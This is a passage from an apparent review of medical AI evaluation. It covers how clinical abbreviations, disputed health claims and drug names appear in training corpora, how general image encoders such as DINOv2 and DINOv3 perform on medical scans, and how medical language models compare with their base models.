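Me-LLaMA gained by far the most and did well on jargon that is common in notes but rare online. With 13 billion parameters, it answered one more question correctly than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. However, its training data included MIMIC-IV notes, the source of MedLingo's questions. It may have trained on the same notes used for the questions, and it certainly trained on the same hospital's shorthand. The result shows that a model can learn this vocabulary from notes, but the gain might be smaller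 on another hospital's notes.

The two OpenBioLLM models did no better than Llama 3, and the team concluded that the newest general models do not necessarily benefit from current medical training. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the newer base model from that of the training data, because OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed whether their data included clinical notes, and no model in the table is known to combine Llama 3 with notes. The base scores given for Llama 3 are also identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so OpenBioLLM may not have been compared with the exact models it was made from. On a test of 100 questions, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

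Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024, scored 0.96 on MedLingo. It was also one of the three graders, though the graders rarely disagreed. General models can therefore close most of this gap, and they have improved a lot since 2024. MedLingo has little room left to measure further progress.

### Where clinical terms appear online

GPT-4o also sorted up to 100 relevant Dolma documents per term by source type. Research publications were the largest source, supplying 33% of the documents for the typical MedLingo term, compared with 46% for CASI. The rest came from a wide range of sites, including commercial health sites, medical dictionaries, blogs and patient forums.

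The mix of sources differed greatly between terms. Research publications accounted for 96% of the documents for DLP (dyslipidemia), patient forums for 61% of those for Abx (antibiotics), and medical dictionaries for 47% of those for EOMI. "BM" came mostly from research papers when it meant bone marrow and mostly from patient forums when it meant breast milk. Adding only journal articles to a corpus would therefore add few examples of some clinical abbreviations.

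Filters can remove medical text from web corpora. C4's developers dropped every page containing a word on a blocklist that includes "sex", an ordinary word in medical writing. The blocklist reduced C4 from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine and health, although the team gives no separate share for medicine.

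Web crawls contain a lot of medical text. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is a labelled collection of 23.6 billion web documents, of which 235 million (about 1%) pass a medical filter. The filter keeps only certain kinds of document, such as academic and reference pages, and only those rated highly correct, so the total share of medical pages is probably higher. Few of these pages are likely to be clinical notes.

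### Disputed medical claims

Web text also teaches models falsehoods. Jia and colleagues chose 12 disputed or debunked claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that magnets treat arthritis. For each claim, they found documents that mentioned its two keywords within 200 characters of each other, and used GPT-4o to classify a sample of them as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither.

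Of the Dolma documents that either supported or rejected the claim about vaccines and autism, an estimated 46,000 (31%) supported it. The share was 61% for the claim about fluoride and cancer and 66% for the one about magnets and arthritis. Supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and seldom from research publications.

The team then asked four general models about each claim in two ways. They asked directly whether there was any evidence for it, and they asked a loaded question that assumed it was true, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" The claim was supported in 10% of answers to direct questions and 31% of answers to loaded ones. With 12 claims and four models, that is about 5 and 15 answers out of 48. All four models correctly answered the direct question about chelation by stating that there was no reliable evidence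 for it, but Flan-T5 answered the loaded question by stating that chelation is used for cancer. Medical models were no safer overall, supporting the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to loaded ones.

The link between models' answers and the corpora is much weaker here than for abbreviations. Models' support for a claim had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the share of documents supporting it and −0.20 with the number of those documents. With only 12 claims, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The change in wording had a clearer effect on the answers than either measure of the training data.

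### Drug names and diseases

Audits of other medical vocabulary show more mixed frequencies. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, found that generic drug names are more common than brand names in web corpora. The median generic name occurred 136,682 times in Dolma, and the median brand name 698 times. When they replaced generic names with brand names in exam questions, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 49.3% and Llama 3 70B's from 76.6% to 69.7%.

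The larger models matched brand and generic names with over 97% accuracy when asked directly, so they knew most of the rarer names. The team suspected that models had memorised exam questions in their original wording. It found text in Dolma overlapping with 99% of the test questions from one exam set, MedQA, and 34% of those from another, MedMCQA. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on Dolma lost three points on MedMCQA after the names were swapped and none on MedQA, which the team took as support for memorisation. But that model scored only 31% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%, so it had little accuracy to lose.

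A more recent audit suggests that when a drug name is rare in the training data, models can partly compensate by using parts of the name. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, searched the corpus of Olmo 3, a fully open model, for 653 drug names. They found that 37 never occurred, another 85 occurred fewer than 100 times, and 28 occurred at least a million times. They then replaced the beginning or ending of each name with invented syllables. If a model treats the made-up "dimicillin" much like ampicillin, it is relying on "-cillin", an ending that penicillin-type antibiotics share.

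In a multiple-choice test, Olmo 3 7B Instruct responded to 384 of the 653 real drug names much as it did to nonsense words. For another 120, it relied mainly on the name's ending. This can lead to errors, as when the model described antazoline, an antihistamine, with the properties of naphazoline, a decongestant. Most clinical abbreviations, such as AVSS, contain no similar clue to what kind of thing they refer to.

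The correlations with frequency were weak. Drug-specific knowledge correlated with a name's count at 0.17 in the multiple-choice test and 0.19 in a test that asked whether a drug suits a condition. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, states that the model relies more on name endings for rarer drugs. The figures support this for multiple choice (−0.21) but not for the other test (−0.06). The calculation excludes the names that the model treated like nonsense, which are more than half of the total.

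*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for racial groups and genders in the Pile, another open corpus. White people were the racial group mentioned most often for 87 of the 89. In official US figures, which covered 15 of the diseases, Indigenous people often had the highest rate. Models trained only on the Pile ranked the groups in an order that had almost no correlation with real prevalence and was usually closer to the corpus counts. The rankings matched those counts no better for frequently mentioned diseases than for rarely mentioned ones.

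Part of the mismatch comes from how the two sets of figures are measured. The corpus figures are total mentions, while the official figures are rates per 10,000 people, so a large group can have the most mentions without having the highest rate. The team also could not exclude phrases such as "white blood cells" from the mention counts.

### Frequency as a cause

Accuracy may correlate with a term's count because the model had more text to learn from, or because terms that are common online are also easier, better explained or closer to everyday language. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) has this problem with rare diseases. The more prevalent diseases in its data are also more famous and probably have more text written about them, so it does not claim to separate the effects of prevalence, fame and amount of text.

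Changing only the training data would separate them. Kandpal and colleagues did this for trivia by deleting documents and retraining, but none of these medical audits did so for a clinical term. A broader experiment could compare models trained on different corpora. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes nine such models, with three model designs each trained on three corpora of 89 billion tokens, one of healthcare text and two of general web text. That study examined bias, including whether models would over- or under-prescribe opioids to different patients, but the same design could measure how well models read shorthand.

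Researchers also cannot use counts to trace what closed models learned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet interpreted AVSS correctly, but nobody outside Anthropic can search its training data to find where it learned the abbreviation.

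## Tests of general image models on medical scans

To test how well a general image encoder represents medical scans, researchers train a small model, called a head, on the encoder's frozen features. They then repeat the test with an encoder trained on medical images. If both encoders get the same labels and the same kind of head, any difference in accuracy must come from the encoders. That difference may not be due only to their training images, because encoders also differ in size, design and training method.

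For classification, the head is usually a linear probe. Segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour, needs a head that labels every pixel. Researchers often score segmentation with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A is the set of pixels the model marked and B is the set inside the reference outline. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and the model marks 150, of which 80 are tumour, the Dice coefficient is (2 × 80) / (150 + 100) = 0.64. *DINO-MVR* (2026), which proposes a new segmentation head for DINOv3, describes frozen-feature tests as measuring which information is accessible in an embedding. The result of such a test can therefore depend on which head is used.

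Many studies do not include an encoder trained on medical images for comparison. Some compare two encoders trained on photographs, which cannot show how much the lack of medical images affects performance because neither encoder was trained on them. Others compare a frozen encoder with a system trained in full for the task, so a poor result could be due to the lack of medical images in pretraining or to freezing the encoder.

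### DINOv2 on radiology and other medical images

Baharoon and colleagues tested DINOv2 on nine public datasets of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, four for classification and five for segmentation. With a linear probe, DINOv2's best AUROC on the NIH chest X-rays was 0.763, against 0.751 for an encoder trained on 14 million labelled photographs. On CheXpert, another chest X-ray dataset, DINOv2 scored 0.821 and the other encoder 0.829. The two were within 0.005 of each other on CT scans for COVID-19 and MRI scans of brain tumours.

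A frozen DINOv2 with a trained head scored 0.64 (an average of Dice and a similar measure) at segmenting abdominal organs on CT, while two networks trained from random weights scored 0.43 and 0.54. On heart MRI scans, both networks did better than DINOv2. Image size explains part of DINOv2's success. When every encoder received images 224 pixels wide, MAE, which was trained on only 1.3 million photographs, beat DINOv2 on four of the five segmentation tasks.

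The study shows that DINOv2 was a good choice among encoders trained on photographs. It included no encoder trained on medical images, so it did not measure how much better one would have been.

DINOv2 did poorly when Baharoon and colleagues classified each X-ray by the labels of the X-rays with the most similar embeddings. Its best AUROC on the NIH set was 0.663, against 0.692 for the best encoder. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*. They compared 18 public encoders, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and several medical ones, and found that two encoders shared, on average, fewer than one of a chest X-ray's ten nearest neighbours. Agreement depended more on the source collection and the angle of the X-ray than on the findings. But classifiers for 14 findings kept 98.7% of their AUROC after a linear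 conversion between two encoders' embeddings. Two encoders can therefore give an X-ray different nearest neighbours and still contain much the same information about disease.

*Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?* (Palés Huix, Ganeshan and colleagues, 2024) reports strong results for DINOv2 after retraining the encoder. The paper is often cited as further evidence that DINOv2 transfers well, but its results with a frozen encoder and a linear layer were weaker. In that setting, DINOv2 beat a standard ImageNet encoder on three of four datasets, mostly by small margins, and did worse than its predecessor, DINO, on three of four.

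The study also provides the sharper test proposed earlier, which compares a more powerful classifier on frozen features with retraining the encoder.

| Images | Measure | Frozen encoder, linear layer | Frozen encoder, large classifier | Retrained encoder, linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.722 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| Mammograms | AUROC | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.966 |
| Skin lesions | Recall | 0.569 | 0.790 | 0.859 |
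| Retinas | Kappa | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.909 |

Recall is the share of true cases found, and kappa measures agreement with the reference grades beyond chance. The large classifier closed 66% to 84% of the gap to the retrained encoder. Most of the useful information was therefore already in DINOv2's output, though a linear layer could not extract it. The classifier also received more input than the linear layer, with an embedding for every image patch instead of a single summary embedding.

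The remaining gap seems to arise in the later layers. Freezing layers up to the eighth block reduced accuracy only slightly, but freezing layers beyond it usually reduced accuracy much more. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, which later layers combine in ways suited to photographs.

### DINOv3 on chest X-rays

The broadest test of DINOv3 is the benchmark that Liu and colleagues posted in September 2025 and revised in January 2026. It covers classification, segmentation and registration (aligning two scans of the same part of the body). The team tested the small, base and large versions, which have roughly 20, 90 and 300 million parameters, and kept the encoder frozen throughout.

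The large version of DINOv3 was tested on chest X-rays against BiomedCLIP, a medical model trained on figures and captions from research articles. On the NIH collection, DINOv3 had an AUROC of 0.787 and BiomedCLIP 0.777. On a pneumonia dataset from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), DINOv3 scored 0.871 and BiomedCLIP 0.883. The scores were reported without confidence intervals, and differences of about 0.01 in opposite directions are best read as a tie.

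However, BiomedCLIP is a weak example of a medical encoder. In *From Embeddings to Accuracy*, Li, Merkow and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on frozen embeddings of 8,842 X-rays in categories such as rib fracture, collapsed lung and feeding tube. BiomedCLIP's best AUROC was 0.830, barely above the 0.818 of an older network trained on photographs. RAD-DINO, trained on chest X-rays, reached 0.911, and MedImageInsight, trained on many kinds of medical image, reached 0.938. Microsoft developed all three medical models, and some of its staff took part in the study.

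A closer comparison is between DINOv2 and RAD-DINO, which have the same architecture and size. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained linear probes on both encoders with the same X-rays of adults. RAD-DINO had an AUROC of 0.923 and DINOv2 had 0.834. They caution that the two encoders' training methods also differ, so the gap of 0.089 may not be due entirely to RAD-DINO's pretraining on X-rays. The gap is still the best estimate here of how much performance an encoder trained on photographs loses on chest X-rays. Comparing DINOv2 only with BiomedCLIP would hide this loss, because BiomedCLIP scored 0.854, close to DINOv2, as it was to DINOv3 in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues.

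### CT scans and the slice-by-slice adapter

On CT-RATE, a set of 47,000 chest CT scans labelled for 18 abnormalities, the best DINOv3 model had an AUROC of 0.798. CT-CLIP, a model trained on CT scans and their reports, had 0.731. Liu and colleagues point out that CT-CLIP learned from only about 50,000 examples. The result therefore shows that pretraining on 1.7 billion photographs can work better than training on a small medical collection, but not what a larger CT collection would achieve.

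DINOv3 takes flat images, so the team passed each CT slice through the encoder separately and averaged the embeddings. This averaging is an adapter that connects a flat-image encoder to a three-dimensional scan, and it can hide small findings. If a nodule appears in 3 of 100 slices and raises one number in the embedding from 0 to 1 in those slices, the average rises to only 0.03.

Liu, Georgescu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification*, used a weighted average instead. If h_s is the embedding of slice s, the weights are

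a_s = exp(h_s · q / √d) / Σ_j exp(h_j · q / √d)

where d is the length of the embedding and q is a list of numbers learned for the task. Slices that resemble q get more weight. In the invented example, if h_s · q / √d is 5 for slices with the nodule and 0 for the rest, the three slices get 82% of the total weight and the pooled number is 0.82.

With this adapter and LoRA, the AUROC of the same DINOv3 encoder rose by 0.11. Some of this gain may have come from better features, because LoRA changes how the encoder processes each slice and the reported gain doesn't separate its effect from that of the weighted average. Across ten CT and MRI tasks, DINOv3 and MedImageInsight both averaged 0.894 when adapted in this way. The team works at Siemens Healthineers and was testing its own method, but it applied that method to both encoders. These results are good evidence that weak adapters have made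 general encoders look worse than they are on CT and MRI. The twelve-task benchmark included no PET scans, tissue slides or electron microscopy.

Segmentation shows a similar problem. Liu and colleagues froze DINOv3, stacked its features from each slice, and trained a light three-dimensional head to draw the outlines. They compared this with nnU-Net, software that builds and trains a network for each dataset. Over the ten CT and MRI tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, nnU-Net's average Dice was 0.81. The task scores for the base and large DINOv3 models average about 0.74, although the paper gives the average as 0.71 for both. nnU-Net scored higher than both on every task. It trained all its weights for each task, so the gap of about 0.08 includes the effect of freezing DINOv3 and using a light head.

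Baharoon and colleagues had shown that the choice of head affects how well organs are outlined. They compared a single linear layer with a larger, trained decoder on the same DINOv2 features. The two did about equally well on lungs, which fill much of an X-ray, but the linear layer did worse on smaller structures. It worked from a 32 by 32 grid stretched to 448 by 448 pixels, which is too coarse for a small organ.

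Registration is less demanding because the encoder only has to give corresponding points similar embeddings. On heart MRI, DINOv3 combined with a hand-designed image descriptor reached a Dice score of 0.759 after alignment, compared with 0.750 for the descriptor alone and 0.738 for VoxelMorph, a network trained for registration. On heart ultrasound, DINOv3 alone scored 0.843, close to VoxelMorph's 0.859.

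### Tissue slides and endoscopy

DINOv3 did much worse on tissue slides. The test used Camelyon16, a set of 399 lymph node slides, some with breast cancer that had spread. Each slide was cut into squares of 224 by 224 pixels. DINOv3 computed an embedding for each square, and a trained head weighted the squares by importance.

| Frozen encoder | Pretraining images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | Tissue slides | 0.965 |
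| CONCH | Tissue slides with text | 0.961 |
| ResNet50 | Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 0.842 |
| DINOv3 small | Photographs | 0.840 |
| DINOv3 base | Photographs | 0.805 |

UNI's lead over DINOv3 is the clearest evidence in the benchmark that the pretraining images matter. All five encoders were frozen and had the same kind of head, and UNI was trained with the DINOv2 method, which is closely related to DINOv3's. UNI is larger than the two DINOv3 models in the table, but size alone is unlikely to explain its lead, since the base DINOv3 did worse than the small one. DINOv3 also did no better than ResNet50, a much older network, even though it was trained on over a thousand times as many images.

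Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 learned to recognise whole objects, whereas pathologists look at cells and fine texture. Image format cannot be the main cause of the loss in performance, because the slides have three colour channels and were input as flat squares, which makes them closer in format to photographs than CT scans are.

Results were mixed on endoscopy images, which come from ordinary colour cameras inside the body. On a set of 380 frames with five kinds of diseased tissue, DINOv3's best average Dice was 0.74, against 0.88 for the best fully trained system. DINOv3 outlined polyps better than any of the 12 trained systems, with a Dice of up to 0.94, but on areas that doctors had marked only as suspicious, its best Dice was 0.44, against 0.83 for the best trained system. Polyps usually stand out from the surrounding tissue, so this fits the prediction that general encoders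 do best on clear outlines. With so few frames, a handful of images could change the scores a lot.

In surgical video, the large DINOv3 model separated instruments from background with an overlap of 0.92, better than the systems it was compared with. It was less good at telling types of instrument apart, scoring 0.64 against 0.76 for the best of the trained systems that need no prompts.

### Electron microscopy

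The electron microscopy datasets contain slices of fly and mouse brain, and the task is to separate individual neurons. The score, called variation of information, adds the error from splitting a neuron into pieces to the error from merging different neurons, so 0 is perfect. On the easiest fly dataset, the best trained system scored 0.57 and the small DINOv3 scored 3.94.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to DINOv3's features being too coarse for thin neuron boundaries. The patch size supports this explanation. DINOv3 produces one embedding for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which in the fly data measures 64 nanometres on each side. A cell membrane is roughly 10 nanometres thick, so a boundary can pass through a patch without being its main content.

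But patch size can't be the whole explanation. The large DINOv3 uses the same patches as the small one, yet its error was less than half as large on every dataset (1.78 on the easiest fly set). The larger network must keep more detail about what lies inside each patch. Its error was still about three to five times that of the best trained system. Enlarging the images before encoding them, so that each patch covers less tissue, would test the explanation directly, but the benchmark doesn't report such a test. It also has no frozen encoder trained on microscopy, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar images and how much from freezing the encoder.

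### PET

PET results were poor, especially for whole-body scans. The table shows the best Dice score for frozen DINOv3 with each type of input, and for systems fully trained on CT and PET together.

| Model and input | Whole-body tumours | Head and neck tumours |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, CT only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DINOv3, PET only | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| DINOv3, CT and PET | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Best trained system, CT and PET | 0.62 | 0.56 |

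Liu and colleagues propose that DINOv3 responds to anatomical structure and cannot interpret PET, which shows tissue activity. Their CT results complicate this explanation, because CT does show anatomy, yet the encoder found essentially no tumour from CT alone. The same encoder outlined organs and tumours reasonably well on other CT scans. The tumours in this benchmark may be hard to see on CT, or the light head may have failed to learn such small targets. A fully trained system using CT alone or PET alone would help to decide between these explanations, but the benchmark does not include one.

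De Maeyer, Brackenier and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv2 for PET*, tested the explanation more directly. They used the DINOv2 method to train an encoder on 16,776 images made from 4,194 PET scans, then compared it with the original DINOv2 and with OmniRad, which was trained by the same method on 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. All three encoders were small and frozen. If the problem is simply that DINOv2 was trained without medical images, OmniRad should outperform it. If the difficulty is specific to PET, only the PET encoder should outperform DINOv2.

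OmniRad did about as well as DINOv2, and the PET encoder did better than both on most tests. The PET encoder outlined prostate cancer more accurately in all 30 comparisons with each of the other models. In predicting which patients with head and neck cancer would relapse first, it ranked 61.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.8% for DINOv2. Its AUROC for distinguishing normal from abnormal scans was 0.055 higher with 10% of the labels, but the difference disappeared with all the labels.

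The results support the idea that models for PET scans need pretraining on PET scans, but the evidence is weaker than the 30 wins suggest. The comparisons reused five splits of the same 90 patients and a test set of only ten patients. The PET encoder's pretraining data also included the relapse scans. The PET encoder received the measured uptake directly, whereas the others received its logarithm, copied into three channels. OmniRad was trained on about a hundredth as many images as DINOv2, so its smaller training set could have offset any benefit from using medical images.

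The tie when all the labels were used suggests that DINOv2's features contained enough information to tell normal from abnormal scans, but that the head needed more examples to extract it. None of these tests isolates brightness, the property that theory suggests DINOv2 may weaken. Researchers could test this by multiplying the uptake in a set of scans by known factors and checking whether a probe can recover those factors.

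### Model size and image resolution

Larger DINOv3 models were not reliably better. AUROC on the NIH chest X-rays rose by only 0.008 from the small model to the large one. The base model did best on CT-RATE. The small model beat the base model on Camelyon16, while the large model was far better than the other two on electron microscopy.

Liu and colleagues do not establish what causes these patterns. Some of the differences may be noise. The test setup may also have held the larger models back on classification. Their longer embeddings give a linear probe more weights to fit, but the team trained the X-ray and CT probes with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data at every model size. Also, a larger model mainly gets better at representing photographs, which helps with scans only where the two share useful features.

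Pretraining on more photographs did not reliably help. *Easy Peeler* (2026) compared small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which Meta trained on about 12 times as many images as DINOv2, on ten image registration datasets. Each model had the higher Dice score on five datasets, and several of the differences were not statistically significant.

On the NIH X-rays, AUROC for all three DINOv3 models peaked with images 512 pixels wide and declined at higher resolutions. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of resolution on 816,183 X-rays from seven collections. They retrained the encoders, so the results cannot be due to frozen encoders. Moving from 224 to 512 pixels helped most with small lesions and findings defined by a boundary, and hardly changed results for large structures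 such as the heart, which are already visible at 224 pixels.

Increasing the resolution from 512 to 1,024 pixels gave a significant gain in only 2 of 15 comparisons. Some models got much worse, including DINOv2, whose AUROC on the NIH collection fell by 0.066. A 1,024-pixel image has 4,096 patches, four times as many as a 512-pixel image, and Meta had adapted DINOv2 only to images 518 pixels wide. DINOv3's training included a high-resolution stage, and the AUROC of its equivalent version changed by no more than 0.004 on any of the three collections. This suggests that the losses come from using an encoder far outside its training resolution, and that the lack of gains comes from the medical findings themselves. Palés Huix and colleagues retrained DINOv2 at 1,024 pixels and did find improvements over 224 pixels on all four of their datasets. However, they did not test 512 pixels, where most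 of the gain may already have occurred.

### From adults to children

Medical encoders can also be applied to images unlike those in their training data. Inácio and colleagues trained classifiers for five labels, including pneumonia and tuberculosis, on adult X-rays and tested them on children's X-rays. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on four of the encoders.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Adults | Children | Drop |
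|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Figures from articles | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.105 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.131 |
| DINOv2 | Photographs | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.262 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays with reports | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.414 |

DINOv2 was only slightly better than guessing on children, and its performance dropped twice as much as RAD-DINO's. Its probe had apparently relied on features that predict disease in adults but not in children. Medical pretraining does not always prevent this. BioViL-T was pretrained on X-rays but did worse than guessing, tending to score healthy children as more likely to have disease than sick ones.

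Age probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The adult and child X-rays come from different collections with different labelling rules, and the children's collection has few positive cases of some diseases. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues trained encoders directly on the same collection of children's X-rays and got an AUROC of only 0.73 to 0.74. They used other labels, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the collection seems difficult even for a model trained on it.

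RAD-DINO may also have had an advantage. Its pretraining data include the Spanish collection PadChest, according to Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, and PadChest's patients range from infants to people over 100. The probe was trained on adults and tested on children, but the RAD-DINO encoder may already have been trained on images of children.

### Fairness between groups of patients

An encoder can also work less well for some patients than for others at the same hospital. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, a 2025 conference abstract, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding, using 243,331 X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC notes. They defined the fairness gap as the difference in false-positive rates between two groups. A false positive is a patient with an abnormality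 whom the classifier labels healthy.

The gap between Black and White patients was 0.071 for a network trained in the ordinary way on labelled X-rays, 0.085 for RAD-DINO and 0.066 for Google's CXR Foundation, another chest X-ray encoder. The 95% confidence interval for the ordinary network, 0.055 to 0.088, includes both of the other values. According to the abstract, the medical encoders' gaps were similar to or sometimes smaller than that of DINOv2, the general-purpose control, but the text gives no figure for DINOv2. This is weak evidence that medical pretraining improves fairness.

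Changing the labels had a more visible effect. The original labels came from software that applies fixed rules to radiologists' reports. When the team extracted the labels with a language model instead, the gap between Black and White patients fell to 0.054 for the ordinary network, 0.068 for RAD-DINO and 0.054 for Google's encoder. Some of the apparent unfairness of image features may therefore come from errors in the labels.

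### Size of the loss by type of image

The table lists the main results from the largest gain for a general encoder to the largest loss. The chest X-ray figures are from Inácio and colleagues' tests of DINOv2, and the others are Liu and colleagues' best results for DINOv3. The order is rough because a difference of 0.1 in AUROC is not equivalent to a difference of 0.1 in Dice.

| Images and task | Measure | General encoder | Comparison model | Difference |
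|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, classification | AUROC | 0.798 | CT-CLIP (medical model): 0.731 | +0.067 |
| Heart MRI, registration | Dice | 0.759 | VoxelMorph (trained for task): 0.738 | +0.021 |
| Heart ultrasound, registration | Dice | 0.843 | VoxelMorph (trained for task): 0.859 | −0.016 |
| CT and MRI, segmentation | Dice | 0.74 | nnU-Net (trained for task): 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Chest X-rays, classification | AUROC | 0.834 | RAD-DINO (medical encoder): 0.923 | −0.089 |
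| Tissue slides, classification | AUROC | 0.840 | UNI (medical encoder): 0.965 | −0.125 |
| Endoscopy, segmentation | Dice | 0.74 | Best system trained for task: 0.88 | −0.14 |
| PET/CT, segmentation | Dice | 0.40 (head and neck), 0.15 (whole body) | Best systems trained for task: 0.56, 0.62 | −0.16, −0.48 |
| Electron microscopy, segmentation | Error | 1.8 to 4.4 | Best systems trained for task: 0.6 to 1.1 | 3 to 5 times the error |

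DINOv3's weaker results on chest X-rays and tissue slides are the easiest to attribute to pretraining, because the encoders it was compared with were frozen too. It trailed by more on endoscopy, PET and electron microscopy, but there it was compared with systems trained in full, and retraining it might remove much of the difference.

A frozen-feature test cannot predict how large the loss would be after retraining, or which encoder would be best. In the study by Palés Huix and colleagues, the original DINO beat DINOv2 on chest X-rays by 0.738 to 0.722 when both were frozen, but DINOv2 led by 0.812 to 0.794 after retraining. Using a larger model does not make up for a lack of retraining either. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues found that frozen features from the largest DINOv3, with about 7 billion parameters, did worse on chest X-rays than retrained models with fewer than 90 million.

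Retraining a model on medical scans does not always improve its performance on types of patients missing from those scans. When Inácio and colleagues retrained only the last block of DINOv2 on adult X-rays, its AUROC on children's X-rays rose from 0.572 to 0.734. When they retrained all of BiomedCLIP on the same adult X-rays, its AUROC on children's X-rays fell from 0.750 to 0.718.

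## Comparisons of medical language models with the general models they came from

The effect of medical training is easier to isolate in language models than in image encoders, because most medical language models began as a general model that anyone can download. Meditron, for example, has the same size and design as its base model, Llama 2, so a difference in their scores should come from the added training, though it can also come from the wording of the prompt, chance, or the way a program reads the answers.

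### Requirements for a fair comparison

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) set the standard for comparing medical models with their base models. Earlier comparisons were often uneven. The developers of Clinical Camel, a medical model made from Llama 2, compared it with GPT-4, which differs from it in far more than medical training. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, checked nine earlier reports on medical models. Six compared the medical model with its base model, and none tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

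The team tuned the prompt for each model separately. A prompt consisted of a question format and, in the 3-shot setting, three solved examples. Eleven formats and ten sets of examples gave 110 combinations. The team tried them all on up to 500 practice questions per dataset and used the model's highest-scoring combination for the test questions.

The prompt formats differed in trivial ways. On one set of questions, Clinical Camel did best when the word "Question" stood between asterisks, and Llama 2 did best when three hash marks came before it. When both models used the prompts chosen for Clinical Camel, it won on 6 of 11 exam datasets and lost on none. When each model used the prompts chosen for it, Clinical Camel won on none and lost on 4.

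The team used the bootstrap to decide whether the medical model won, lost or tied. A program draws a new test set by picking questions at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and subtracts the general model's accuracy from the medical model's. It does this 10,000 times. The medical model wins if the middle 95% of these differences are all above zero, loses if they are all below zero, and ties otherwise.

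Suppose a test has 1,273 questions, as the MedQA exam set does. The medical model correctly answers 110 questions that the base model gets wrong, and the base model correctly answers 85 that the medical model gets wrong. The medical model leads by 2.0 percentage points, but the result counts as a tie because the 95% interval, from about −0.2 to 4.1, includes zero. On a 100-question test with the same rate of disagreement, a lead would have to exceed 7 points to count as a win. Nine of the study's 13 exam datasets have between 100 and 310 questions, so there may be real differences of a few points in some of the comparisons counted as ties.

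### Medical exam questions

The 2024 study compared seven medical language models with their base models. In the 3-shot setting, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The table shows each model's percentages converted into numbers of datasets.

| Medical model | Base model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 6 | 7 | 0 |
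| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Meditron 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Meditron 7B and BioMedGPT-LM account for 22 of the 34 losses. The other five models tied in most of their comparisons (40 of 63), won 11 and lost 12.

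Many of the losses also seem to come from answers in the wrong format. The main test counted an answer as wrong if the model repeated all the options or gave an ambiguous reply. When the team restricted the models to choosing among the answer letters, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, ties rose to 74.1%, and wins hardly changed at 11.2%. The added training had apparently made some models worse at answering in the required format without reducing their medical knowledge.

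BioMistral was the only medical model that beat its base model more often than it lost to it, both with and without solved examples, and the two models scored low. OpenBioLLM 70B did well with three solved examples, but without any it beat its base model on one dataset and lost on three.

Jeong and colleagues also showed that a less careful test could reverse the conclusion. Without solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons. This rose to 70.5% when the team tuned the prompts only for the medical models and counted any higher score as a win. For two medical models that also take images, the same changes raised wins from 6.3% to 62.5%.

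The gains may be small partly because the base models had already been trained on much of the material. Developers trained nearly all the medical models mainly on PubMed articles, which open pretraining corpora often include. In terms of the earlier gradient argument, they raised the share of a kind of text that was never very rare.

### Clinical notes and fine-tuning

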